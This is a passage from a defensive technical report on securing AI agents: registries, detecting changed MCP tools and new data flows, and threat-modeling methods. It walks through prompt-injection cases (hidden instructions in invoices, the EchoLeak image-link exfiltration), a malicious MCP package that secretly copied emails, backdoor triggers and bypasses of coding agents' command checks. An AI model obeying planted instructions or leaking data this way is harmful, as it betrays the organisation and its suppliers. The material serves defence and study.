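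Comparing only the totals can hide most of the differences between the registry and what discovery finds. Suppose the registry has 40 agents and discovery finds 43. The totals differ by three, but the company could still have 16 cases to resolve. For example, 31 agents might match their registry entries, while 5 run with different details, 4 are registered but not found, and 7 are found but not registered.

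An agent missing from a scan may only be between runs. One that prepares the annual accounts will be missing from almost every scan, so its register entry should state how often it normally runs. Agents can also go missing because of a fault in the discovery software. If 20 agents on the same platform disappear overnight, the software has probably lost its access to that platform.

When a company finds an unlisted agent, it should find out how the agent got access. If the company issues credentials only to registered agents, the agent must have used another route, such as an employee's password or an old API key. Unless the company closes that route as well as registering the agent, other unregistered agents could use it. The company should also check what depends on the agent before stopping it. If the clerk's agent has been updating bank details for months, purchasing may depend on it,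 so the company could first remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and let it continue with less dangerous work.

Agents that differ from their entries are the easiest to miss because their names still match. The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they run the expected, unmodified code. This would catch an altered program, but not necessarily a new permission that someone granted in another system. Tripathi and colleagues save a service's security profile at approval and require a new review if the profile changes. In their tests, this stopped or held 61 of 62 forbidden actions involving changed or out-of-date profiles.

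The list of running agents has to come from a different source than the registry. If the same platform registers every new agent and supplies the list of running agents, the list and the registry will always match, and agents outside the platform will be missing from both.

The company can check for unregistered sub-agents by comparing the MCP server's log with the registry service's log over a whole day. A snapshot of what is running at one moment doesn't work for sub-agents that live for seconds. Every call in the MCP server's log should have a token that the registry service issued, and the token should match a registry entry that names the sub-agent's parent. If the server recorded 412 attachment readers and the registry service started 400, the company needs to explain the other twelve. They could be duplicates from failed attempts, or someone may have found a way to start the sub-agent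 without the policy check.

### Retiring agents

Unused agents still have credentials that attackers could steal, yet only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

Suspending an agent before deleting it is safer, because anyone who depends on it will notice and restoring it takes a minute. ABT Labs recommends marking each registry entry as active, suspended or decommissioned. When an agent has been idle for longer than its normal interval, the company asks the owner whether anyone still needs it. If the owner says no or doesn't answer, the company suspends the agent and blocks its credentials. After another full interval without complaints, the company can retire it permanently.

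To retire an agent, the company has to delete it from its platform, revoke its keys and OAuth grants, remove its schedule, and decide what to do with its scripts and memory files. The inventory graph can show whether another agent still reads those files. If the retired agent could start sub-agents, the service should stop any that are still running and refuse new ones. The company should keep the registry entry and mark it as decommissioned, because an investigator may later need to know what "invoice-agent/run-212" was.

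Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately. Many services check only the signature and expiry time, not the server that issued the token, so they will accept a cancelled token until it expires. This hardly matters for five-minute tokens, but a token that lasts a year could still work months after the agent is gone.

A common reason companies fail to retire agents properly is that the owner leaves. If a clerk leaves and the company closes their account, any agent using it will stop, perhaps in the middle of a supplier update. If the company keeps the account open, the agent continues without an owner. The company should transfer or retire an employee's agents before the employee's last day, which it can do only if the registry lists them.

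### Workarounds and automatic enrolment

Strict registration can lead to more unregistered agents. If it takes three weeks to register an agent and ten minutes to paste a password into an unregistered one, some employees will paste the password. The registry will then look complete but omit the riskiest agents. NIST says of consumer agents that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure path is also the easy one, and the same is likely true of employees. NIST also notes that agents running on laptops under a user's account make a central registry hard to maintain, and many programmers prefer to work that way. There seem to be no published measurements of how much stricter registration increases the number of unregistered agents.

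It makes more sense for a person to approve a definition once and for software to check the instances, with a new approval only when the definition changes. Asking a person to approve every start would not help. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" without reading them, and the finance manager would soon do the same with 400 attachment readers a day.

Automatic enrolment avoids the delay because the platform or discovery software adds each agent to the registry as soon as it appears, without the employee doing anything. But the registry then contains agents that nobody has assessed. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article that Cisco sponsored, Cisco's Matt Caulfield says that employers interview and check people over weeks or months, but "hire" agents in minutes. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly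 argues that an identity establishes who an agent is, but not whether to let it in. An automatically enrolled agent can have a valid identity, a named owner and a complete delegation chain, and still send customer data to the wrong place.

The objection is right about approval, but agents still belong in the inventory. The company can enrol every agent automatically with very little access and a status such as "recorded, not approved". An agent that only reads its owner's calendar might need no further review. The clerk's agent would need a person's approval before it could edit bank details.

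Reviewing the agents with the riskiest permissions first keeps the work manageable. If discovery enrols 2,000 agents and each review takes half an hour, one person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months. If only 100 of them can change important records or send data outside the company, that person could review those in a little over a week and leave the others with their limited access. The company has to work out each agent's effective permissions before it can decide which reviews can wait.

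## Detecting changed tools and new data flows

An approved agent can become more dangerous while its definition stays the same. One of its tools may change, or the agent may start sharing data with another team's agent. The registry entry would still look correct in both cases.

### How a server announces a changed tool list

An MCP client can learn of a change from a notice or an expiry time. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), part of the specification's July revision, the client opens a long-lived connection and lists the kinds of notice it wants. The server must not send any other kind, so a client that doesn't ask for notices about tools gets no notice when they change. The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to request the tool list again and work out what is different.

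Each tool list comes with an expiry time that sets how long the client may reuse the list, for example five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this time a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools sooner. Some servers don't offer notices of tool changes, so their clients rely on the expiry time alone.

In practice, clients may ignore the notices they get. A thread on the forum for Cursor, a coding product, reports that Cursor did not act on them during a session. Older servers also follow different rules, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the specification sets no date for retiring the earlier versions.

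This keeps the agent's software working, but none of it reaches the security team. The team needs a program that fetches each server's tool list and compares it with the approved one. The program should use the agent's own access rights, since a server may show different tools to different users. A malicious server could still show the program one list and the agent another. The check is therefore safest in a proxy, a program between the agent and the server that receives the same list as the agent.

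### Why a new description can change an agent's behaviour

Suppose a programmer edits the description of the invoice company's drafting tool, so that the amount field reads "total before tax" instead of "total including tax". The code and the accepted inputs stay the same, but the invoice agent starts to draft payments that are too small. The tool's check against the open order won't stop them, because it only rejects amounts that are too large.

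A model learns how to use a tool by reading its description, so the description works as an instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a program that loads new code while running. Web browsers have the same problem with scripts from other sites. They limit what such a script can do and can check that it hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. Agents mostly lack both protections.

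A hostile server could put harmful instructions for the agent in a tool description, but ordinary edits are probably far more common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a scan of the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, which found no openly planted instructions in tool descriptions. The scanner looks for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

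Ordinary edits to tools can also make agents perform worse. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks before and after a language model modified the tools of 123 MCP servers in ways that real developers do. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors. The edits included new tools and new inputs as well as new wording, so these figures do not isolate the effect of descriptions. Adding or modifying tools reduced performance most, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

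### Pins, hashes, signatures and allow lists

MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is still the one someone approved, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. A company has to add its own checks.

| Check | What the company saves | What it detects or stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The exact version of a package | Automatic updates | Changes on a remote server, or in code that the package downloads as it runs |
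| Package hash | A hash of the installed files | Different files under the same version number | The same changes as a version pin |
| Definition hash | A hash of each tool's name, description and inputs | New wording or new inputs | New code behind the same definition |
| Signature | The publisher's public key | Files that someone else has altered | A harmful release by the publisher |
| Allow list | The approved servers and tools | Unknown servers and extra tools | Changes inside an approved tool |

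To compute definition hashes, a program fetches the tool list, puts each tool's fields in a fixed order and hashes each tool separately. The fixed order prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different sequence. Separate hashes show which tool changed. The company should also save the full text of each definition, because a reviewer can't recover the old description from a hash.

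Requiring users to approve a tool again whenever its hash changes leads to a lot of approvals. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) extracted the tools from 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and compared each release with the one before. Users would have had to approve 1,197 changed tools again if the hash covered only a tool's inputs, and 2,004 if it also covered descriptions. The official reference servers needed about one new approval for every three upgrades, while the popular third-party servers needed about eight for every upgrade.

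It would be a mistake for a company to automatically accept any tool change that leaves old calls valid. Of the 1,197 tools with changed inputs, 580 met this condition, but 412 of those also accepted something new. For example, one tool that runs commands on the user's computer gained an option to choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell might not work in another. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the changes gave the agent new control over something important, such as where data goes.

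Their own rule requires approval only if the new version might accept a value that the old one did not. This reduces the number of approvals from 1,197 to 645. However, the rule does not cover descriptions, and 807 tools had new wording but unchanged inputs. A company that also reviews wording would therefore need at least 1,452 approvals instead of 2,004, a much smaller reduction.

Most companies can't rely on their agent software to request approval again when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight clients and scanners and found none that does so when a tool's inputs widen, though they could not determine this for two. VS Code, for example, keeps the old approval as long as the tool's identifier is the same. The researchers built a proxy that hides a changed tool from the model and refuses calls to it until a person decides whether to allow it. The prototype added about half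 a millisecond per call, but it handles only local servers, one at a time. For remote servers, enforcing an allow list at a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) has been easier since July, when Model Context Protocol began putting the tool's name in a header that the gateway can read without opening the message.

### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi said the first fifteen versions did only that, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer.

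ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The package entered a public database of software flaws the next day as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted it from npm, the public store that distributed it, but this did not affect copies people had already installed.

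The developer was also impersonating Postmark, which stated that it had no connection with the developer and had never published its own MCP server on npm. Users trusted the package partly because it had worked well for fifteen versions, and perhaps partly because of its name, which the developer had no right to use.

The amount of stolen email is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that this meant about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643, so 1,500 a week can't have lasted much longer than a week. Koi also sells a product that detects such packages. The true figures may be much lower.

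The checks in the table would have had mixed results in this case. A version pin would have kept the clean version in place until someone chose to upgrade. A definition hash would probably have stayed the same, because Koi reports that the extra line was the only change. A signature check would have passed, because the same developer published every version. A package hash would have changed, but it changes with every release, so it would have helped only if someone then compared the code and noticed the new line. The simplest protection was to ask Postmark whether the package was official before adding it to the allow list.

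Another approach is to test what a tool does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends a tool a set of valid requests when a company approves it and stores the responses, except for details that always differ, such as timestamps. The software later repeats a random selection of the requests and compares the responses. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools on real servers responded differently, although their versions were pinned. Some of these differences were only new data, such as the weather. Three appeared after the same versions were reinstalled, perhaps because other software that the tools depend on had changed.

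This test can find changes that no definition hash would reveal, but it would probably have missed postmark-mcp. An email tool returns the same confirmation whether or not it sends a hidden copy, so someone had to look at where the emails went to find the copies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged. The requests also have real effects if the tool sends messages or drafts payments, so a company would have to run them against a test account.

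### How often tools change

Several studies have measured change among MCP servers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the public registry for 89 days. Kraishan compared versions the same registry had stored over about eleven months, and Liu and colleagues studied packages on npm. Their results look inconsistent because each study counted something different.

| Study | What it followed | What changed |
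|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry entries with more than one version | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | All active registry entries | 11.9% changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description |
| Liu and colleagues | The original tools of 515 servers | The latest versions had modified 32.5% and dropped 22.1% |

Kraishan's figure is high partly because it excludes servers that had published only one version. It would be 21% if it were a share of all 21,643 servers in the registry. Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed "silently", meaning that the names stayed the same while the content or destination changed. Most of these servers had rewritten their description, which the registry limits to 100 characters, so many of the changes may be trivial.

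The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Most were probably routine moves, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A company could save each server's host address with the other approved details and treat a server whose address changes as a new server.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan and Bharti measured changes to the entries, not the tools. Liu and colleagues studied the tools themselves, and their results suggest that a company that keeps its servers up to date should expect about half of its original tools to change or disappear eventually. In Bharti's data, though, three-quarters of the entries never changed in the 89 days, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. There seem to be no comparable measurements for skills.

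### Drawing a data-flow diagram from traces

Agents can use unchanged tools to move data in new ways, and a team can see this in traces. A trace records what happened in response to one request and consists of spans, one for each step. Each span has a name, a start and end time, and the identifier of the span that caused it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces and other records of running software. Its conventions for generative AI set common labels for steps such as running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, and for details such as the names of the agent and tool, so a company can analyse traces from different vendors' agents with one program.

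A trace breaks off when one program calls another, unless the caller passes on the trace's identifier. Since July, the Model Context Protocol has had standard fields for passing it on. If both programs support these fields, a tool's database query can appear in the same trace as the model's decision to call the tool.

A program can turn the traces into an observed data-flow diagram in four steps:

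1. It replaces each agent instance with its definition, so that 400 runs of the invoice agent become one circle.
2. It turns each span into one or more arrows that follow the data. If an agent reads a file, the arrow runs from the file to the agent, although the agent made the call.
3. It merges identical arrows and keeps a count, the first and last dates, and an example trace.
4. It compares the result with the recorded diagram. An arrow that appears only in the observed diagram is a new data flow or one that somebody forgot to record.

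Suppose the finance department gives the invoice agent a memory tool, so that it can keep notes on how each supplier sends its bills. The memory is a shared service. The facilities team's delivery agent, which emails suppliers to arrange deliveries, already reads it for loading instructions. One day's traces contain these steps:

| Time | Trace | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | A | Invoice agent | Reads email 8841, an invoice from supplier 114 |
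| 09:14:09 | A | Invoice agent | Looks up supplier 114's open orders |
| 09:14:15 | A | Invoice agent | Writes note 52 to the shared memory |
| 13:40:13 | B | Delivery agent | Searches the shared memory and receives note 52 |
| 13:40:30 | B | Delivery agent | Emails supplier 207 |

Note 52 reads: "Supplier 114 bills in two parts. Agreed price €18.40 a box until March." Supplier 207 sells the same boxes.

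The new edge runs from the invoice agent to the shared memory. The edge from the memory to the delivery agent already existed, so the two now form a path from one supplier's invoice to an email to its competitor. The traces show that the delivery agent had the price when it wrote the email, but they don't prove that the email mentioned the price.

OpenTelemetry doesn't connect traces A and B, because a trace's identifier travels with a call and not with a stored note. The program has to match the traces by the note's number, which works only if the memory tool records the number of every note a search returns. If it records only "memory search", the diagram will show that both agents use the store, but not what passed between them.

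As with the supplier register, separate reviews of the two agents could miss this path. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) warns that memory services and channels between agents may cross trust boundaries even when the model is well protected.

### Checking the diagram against network records

Traces come from the software they describe, so a faulty or hostile tool can omit steps. Firewalls and similar equipment keep separate records of which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent.

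For each connection in these records, a program looks for a span that explains it. The invoice company's MCP server might make 1,200 connections in a day, of which 1,188 match a tool call within a few seconds. If the other twelve all go to an unfamiliar address, someone should find out why. The cause may be harmless, such as a check for software updates. The amount of data is also a clue. A supplier lookup that normally sends a few hundred bytes should not send 40 megabytes. Both checks work best if each tool runs in its own container with its own network address, so analysts can tell the tools apart.

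Network records cannot show what happens inside a permitted service. The hidden copies from postmark-mcp probably left through Postmark along with the original emails, in which case a list of connections would have looked normal. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the extra recipient. Likewise, confirming that note 52 moved from one agent to the other requires the memory service's own log, because network records can show only that both agents contacted the service.

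### Labels that show where data may go

An arrow in the diagram shows that data moved, but not whether it should have. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it attached wherever the data goes. FIDES, an agent design that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, uses confidentiality labels to record who may read the data and integrity labels to record whether it comes from a trusted source.

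When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

> readers(result) = readers(first input) ∩ readers(second input)

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is labeled trusted only if both are trusted. Likewise, the model's output is labeled trusted only if everything in its context is, because nobody can tell which parts of the text influenced what the model wrote. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the label with the company's policy, so a hidden instruction that manipulates the model still can't change the policy.

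In the example, the labels look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 114's invoice | Finance, supplier 114 | No |
| Supplier 114's open orders | Finance, purchasing, supplier 114 | Yes |
| Note 52, based on both | Finance, supplier 114 | No |
| Loading instructions | Facilities, all suppliers | Yes |
| Delivery agent's context, with note 52 and the instructions | Supplier 114 | No |

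Note 52 crosses the first trust boundary at 13:40:13, when data that only finance and supplier 114 may read reaches an agent that works for facilities. The email crosses a second boundary at 13:40:30, when it goes from the company to supplier 207, which isn't allowed to read the data either. If the memory service had enforced the labels, it would have withheld the note, and the delivery agent could have written its email without the note.

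The integrity label also shows that the note is based on an email from outside the company, even though the delivery agent receives it from the company's own memory, where it looks like internal information. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction, the invoice agent could have copied it into the note. A policy could therefore bar the delivery agent from sending emails after it reads untrusted text.

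Strict labels can make an agent useless. The invoice agent has to read a stranger's email before it can draft a payment, so a rule that untrusted text must never lead to a payment draft would block every draft. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping some tool results out of the main model's context. The model can pass a hidden result to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract one limited detail, such as the amount. A company can also let a person relax a label. For example, someone in finance might let facilities see that supplier 114 bills in two parts, but not see the price.

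Labels also depend on tools having clear functions, which Christodorescu and colleagues name as a key assumption of FIDES and a similar design. Writing a rule for a tool called "send email" is fairly easy, but writing one for an agent that works by clicking on a screen is very hard.

A company can benefit from labels without rebuilding its agents. It can label its main data stores and have a program work out the other labels afterwards from the traces. This would have picked out the email to supplier 207 from thousands of harmless ones, though it would not have stopped it. Whether or not the company rebuilds its agents, the memory service has to store each note's label with the note, or the label will be lost before the delivery agent reads the note.

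### What the records miss

If a supplier runs a tool, the company's trace usually ends when the request reaches the supplier. The diagram can show that an invoice went to an outside translation service, but not whether the service kept a copy or sent it to another company. The company has to rely on the contract for that.

Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces, because storing all of them is expensive. If a company keeps a share p of its traces at random, the chance that it records a flow at least once in n uses is:

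> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a company samples 1% of its traces, a flow that happens once a day has only a 26% chance of appearing in the sample within 30 days. Flows through shared memory are even harder to catch, because the company needs the traces of both the agent writing the note and the agent reading it. If it samples those traces independently, it keeps both for only 1 in 10,000 exchanges. With one exchange a day, the chance of keeping a matching pair within 30 days is about 0.3%. A better method is to extract the arrows and note numbers from every trace first and sample only the remaining data.

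A diagram built from observed flows shows only what has already happened. The delivery agent might have permission to read the invoice agent's notes for months before a search returns one. The permissions in the inventory graph show these possible flows, so a company needs both the diagram and the graph. It could draw observed flows as solid lines and possible ones as dotted lines, then remove any unneeded permissions behind the dotted lines.

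The traces can become a security problem. If they include the full text of prompts and tool results, the trace store will contain every invoice, note and email that the agents handled, and the engineers who read it may have no right to see them. Names, times and identifiers are usually enough for the diagram. If the program has to compare sensitive values, it can compare hashes made with a secret key. An ordinary hash of a bank account number gives little protection, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

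Some trace data also leaves the company, so monitoring can itself create a new data flow. The fields that MCP now uses for traces include "baggage", extra values that a program can attach to each call. A programmer might add a customer's name to make internal searches easier, and the agent would then send it to every outside server it calls. The company should remove baggage from calls to outside servers.

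## What to model when the structure is not fixed

Once a company can detect new agents, tools and data flows, it has to decide which to draw. At 400 invoices a day, a diagram of every invoice agent and attachment reader would gain and lose about 800 circles a day, so it would be out of date before anyone could review it. A diagram of the original design would stay readable, but it would leave out the attachment reader, the shared memory and the clerk's agent.

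*When Child Inherits* (2026), which demonstrates attacks on multi-agent systems, notes that these systems can create and end agents continuously. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) covers a harder case, in which a model designs the arrangement of agents while the system runs. An attacker could trick that model into connecting a public chatbot to a confidential database. Because nobody can analyse such an arrangement in advance, the paper describes a stark choice between accepting unverified structures and limiting what agents can do. Teams may have another option in practice, because they can analyse things that change less often than the agents, such as the agents' permissions or the losses the team wants to prevent.

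### Threat templates

A threat template is a threat model that a team writes once for one kind of component and applies to every copy. For the attachment reader, the team would start from the approved definition.

| Part of the template | Entry for the attachment reader |
|---|---|
| Data flows | One email's files in; supplier's name, invoice number and amount out |
| Trust boundaries | Between the files and the reader; between the reader and the invoice agent |
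| Threats | A hidden instruction changes the amount; a huge file uses up the budget |
| Controls | The drafting tool's check against the open order; a budget of $0.20 |
| Assumptions | Only the mailbox tool, no memory, no sub-agents |

The same threats and controls apply to every reader that meets the assumptions, so 400 readers need no more review than one. The registry service can check the assumptions whenever a reader starts.

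Components that nobody has reviewed need a template too. When an agent has just written a script, the team could assume that it is hostile and can use everything the agent can. This will often overstate the danger, but the team can add the script to the threat model as soon as discovery finds it.

*Templates*, part of an online playbook for agents, has fields that describe an application as a whole, including its business importance, its users and which of three levels of autonomy it has. The invoice agent does not fit any one level, because it looks up suppliers without asking but a person decides on every payment. A company would do better to record autonomy for each tool. The playbook's *Case Studies* include an expense-reimbursement agent that resembles the invoice agent. The case studies describe plausible threats, not real incidents, and readers can adapt them to their own systems.

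Templates are poor at catching threats that arise from combinations of agents. The reporting agent and the notices agent described earlier could each match a harmless template, even though together they can leak bank details. There seems to be no published test of whether templates help teams find more threats.

### The worst agent that policy permits

A team can also work out what the worst agent permitted by company policy could do, without modeling individual agents. This analysis requires the policy and the effective permissions, and it produces a list of possible losses and the controls that limit them.

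Suppose the invoice company has 300 open orders worth €600,000 in total, and the largest is worth €20,000. After reading one hostile email, the worst permitted invoice agent could draft a payment for every order. The drafting tool would accept every draft because none exceeds the amount of its order, so only the approver could stop the payments. If the MCP server allowed only one draft per email, a single email could put at most €20,000 at risk.

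The result does not depend on which model the agent uses or how well it resists hidden instructions. It also applies to the attachment readers, as long as the company enforces the rule that a child agent has no more authority than its parent.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies a similar idea to three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. It identifies which groups of participants could jointly cause each of 599 outcomes, and compares 13 configurations. By this analysis, a control matters only if it removes a route to an outcome or requires more participants on the remaining routes. At the invoice company, the agent and the approver must act together to release a payment. Changing a supplier's bank details used to require the clerk, but now the clerk's agent can do it alone. Requiring a second person's approval for that change would matter, but showing the clerk a warning would not,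 because the agent could still make the change alone.

The researchers also found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The consequences depended on whether a separate limit on resources still applied after a command got past the checks. A team should therefore treat only software-enforced limits as protection, and assume that each one may fail.

This method misses agents outside the policy. If the clerk's agent uses the clerk's password, the team has to assume that it can do everything the clerk can. The method also does not estimate likelihoods or show how an attack would unfold, so it helps little with monitoring. Parisel therefore presents the analysis of combined permissions as a way to find places that need run-time checks or human approval, not as a substitute for them.

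### Starting from assets

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, all of Intel, 2025) proposes starting from what an attacker could do to each asset. It defines eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, and the criteria and results of validation or monitoring.

They also split the usual categories of reading and changing data into finer grades. An attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer something about it or only see when it is in use. An attacker may also be able to change anything, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly or "contribute", which means adding data without being able to read the rest. Contributing is the capability that makes prompt injection possible, and every supplier who can email an invoice has it. The ninth capability is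 withholding an asset.

The team records these capabilities in an "adversary footprint". Separately, it keeps a library of attacks with the minimum capabilities that each one requires. A program compares the two:

- A hidden instruction requires only the ability to contribute to the agent's inputs, so the program marks it as possible.
- A backdoor, a planted weakness that a secret pattern triggers, also requires the ability to add training data. The company cannot inspect the provider's training, so it writes down an assumption, with a reason such as the provider's reputation. If it assumes that suppliers cannot add training data, the program rules the attack out for them.

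The footprint and the library are separate, so the team can reuse one when the other changes. Sub-agents add little work. For example, a supplier can influence the attachment reader's output, which becomes the invoice agent's input, but one entry covers this risk for every attachment reader.

The eight types can miss dangers in the ordinary software around a model. When the drafting tool copies a criminal's bank account from the supplier register, the account never passes through the invoice agent's model, so the company still needs its usual inventory. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also go beyond the eight types in their own example of a coding agent, adding command access, project files and credentials.

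The matching rule checks each requirement separately, so it could combine a supplier's access with an employee's and report an attack that neither could carry out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering different attackers, and the simplest way to do this is to run the comparison once for each.

The method is supported by two worked examples, the coding agent and a system that searches company documents. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which presented an earlier method and a tool called ThreatFinderAI, did include a user study. Participants re-created a threat model from a given design and commented on the tool's usability, but they did not have to update the model after a change.

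### Layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, presents MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers. The team assigns its components to the layers, goes through the threats that Huang lists for each, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. Finally, it ranks the threats, plans controls and monitors the system.

| Layer | At the invoice company | A threat from Huang's list |
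|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Rented language model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier register, shared memory | Someone alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that runs the agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | MCP server and its containers | A container image contains malicious code |
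| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and traces | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Registry service | The list covers AI security agents, which the company does not use |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Invoice agent, clerk's agent, delivery agent | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing a tool |

The layers are a good checklist for parts that a team might forget, such as the logs, but they show much less about how the parts connect. The clerk's agent is one more entry in layer 7 and the register is already in layer 2, so the team still has to notice the link between them.

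Huang also lists threats for common arrangements of agents. Huang's example for a hierarchy is an attacker who takes over a senior agent to control its subordinates. In the invoice company, the danger comes mainly from a subordinate, because the attachment reader sees the hostile file and may mislead its parent.

The boundaries between layers are also unclear. Huang puts tool misuse in layer 7, but *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) discusses tool use under layers 3 and 4. Two teams could easily file the same threat under different layers.

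The evidence for MAESTRO comes from worked examples and its developers' experience. Leath and Huang used Leath's tool to scan the code of one example agent and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. They did not compare the results with an independent list of the agent's threats, so the number of threats the tool missed is unknown. The scan mainly covers layers 1 to 3, because source code contains little about the other four. The playbook's *Overview* recommends using MAESTRO to complement the threat list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that list to systems with several agents.

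### Attack scenarios

In the conference slides *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider uses the EchoLeak attack to argue for following an attack from start to finish. Researchers used EchoLeak in June 2025 to show that one email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data without anyone clicking on anything. The email contained invisible instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of recent emails, Copilot read the instructions and wrote an image link with confidential text in the address. The user's browser loaded the image, which sent the text to the attacker. The mail intake, search, model and tools could each have passed a separate review. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

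*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes a procedure in which the team sorts the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents) and lists the ways an attacker could enter each. The team then traces realistic attacks from zone to zone and turns the worst into attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.

For the invoice company, one goal would be to have a genuine payment sent to a criminal's account. All three of these steps have to happen:

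- The criminal's account gets into the supplier register, by any of three routes:
  - The clerk's agent follows a request in an email.
  - The criminal deceives the clerk.
  - The criminal steals a login for the register.
- A genuine invoice arrives and the invoice agent drafts the payment.
- The approver sees the right supplier and amount, and releases it.

The last two steps are normal business, so the company has to stop the first. Schneider suggests adding estimates to a tree and recalculating it with a control switched on or off. If the three routes had a 20%, 5% and 1% chance of succeeding in a year, independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

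> 1 − (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 25%

If the clerk's agent could no longer edit bank details, the chance would fall to about 6%. If someone instead phoned the supplier about each new account and stopped nine in ten false changes, it would fall to about 2.5%. These figures rest on guesses, but the comparison is useful. The phone call can catch false changes made through any of the three routes, and through a fourth if another agent gained access to the register.

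As a partial safeguard against attacks that teams don't think of, Schneider recommends checking every agent session for three properties that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, it takes in text from unvetted sources, and it can send information to outsiders. The delivery agent has all three when it reads note 52 and emails suppliers. The invoice agent wrote that note, but it has only two of the properties because it cannot send anything outside the company.

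Software can search for such paths. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of steps that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then out of the system, even if each is harmless by itself. Snyk's research division offers a preview of the search in its scanning tool, according to Invariant Labs' *Toxic flow analysis*. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* calls the technique promising but in its early stages.

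Schneider's method comes from consulting work and uses worked scenarios, three of which are in the slides. No one has published a count of the threats it finds that other methods miss.

### Unsafe interactions between sound parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure to control how parts interact, which can happen even if every part works as designed. STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks.

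The team first lists the losses it cannot accept, such as paying a criminal. It then draws who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. Next, it considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For "draft a payment", they might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does it when it should not | It drafts a payment for an invoice that the company has already paid |
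| The agent does not do it when it should | It never sees a misfiled invoice, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| The timing or order is wrong | It drafts a payment after the bank details change but before anyone confirms them |
| It continues too long or stops too soon | It works through a queue of invoices after the finance manager has suspended it |

Finally, the team works out what could cause each case and writes a rule to prevent it. In the third row, the clerk's agent, the drafting tool and the approver can all work correctly and still pay a criminal, so the rule is that nobody may pay a changed account until a person has confirmed it. Unlike the attack tree, the analysis also covers mistakes, such as a duplicate payment.

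Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting and reveals a private medical appointment in its email to coworkers. From this loss they derive a rule that an email must not contain event details private to anyone other than its recipient. Software outside the agent would block some sequences of tool calls, require others, allow others without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user.

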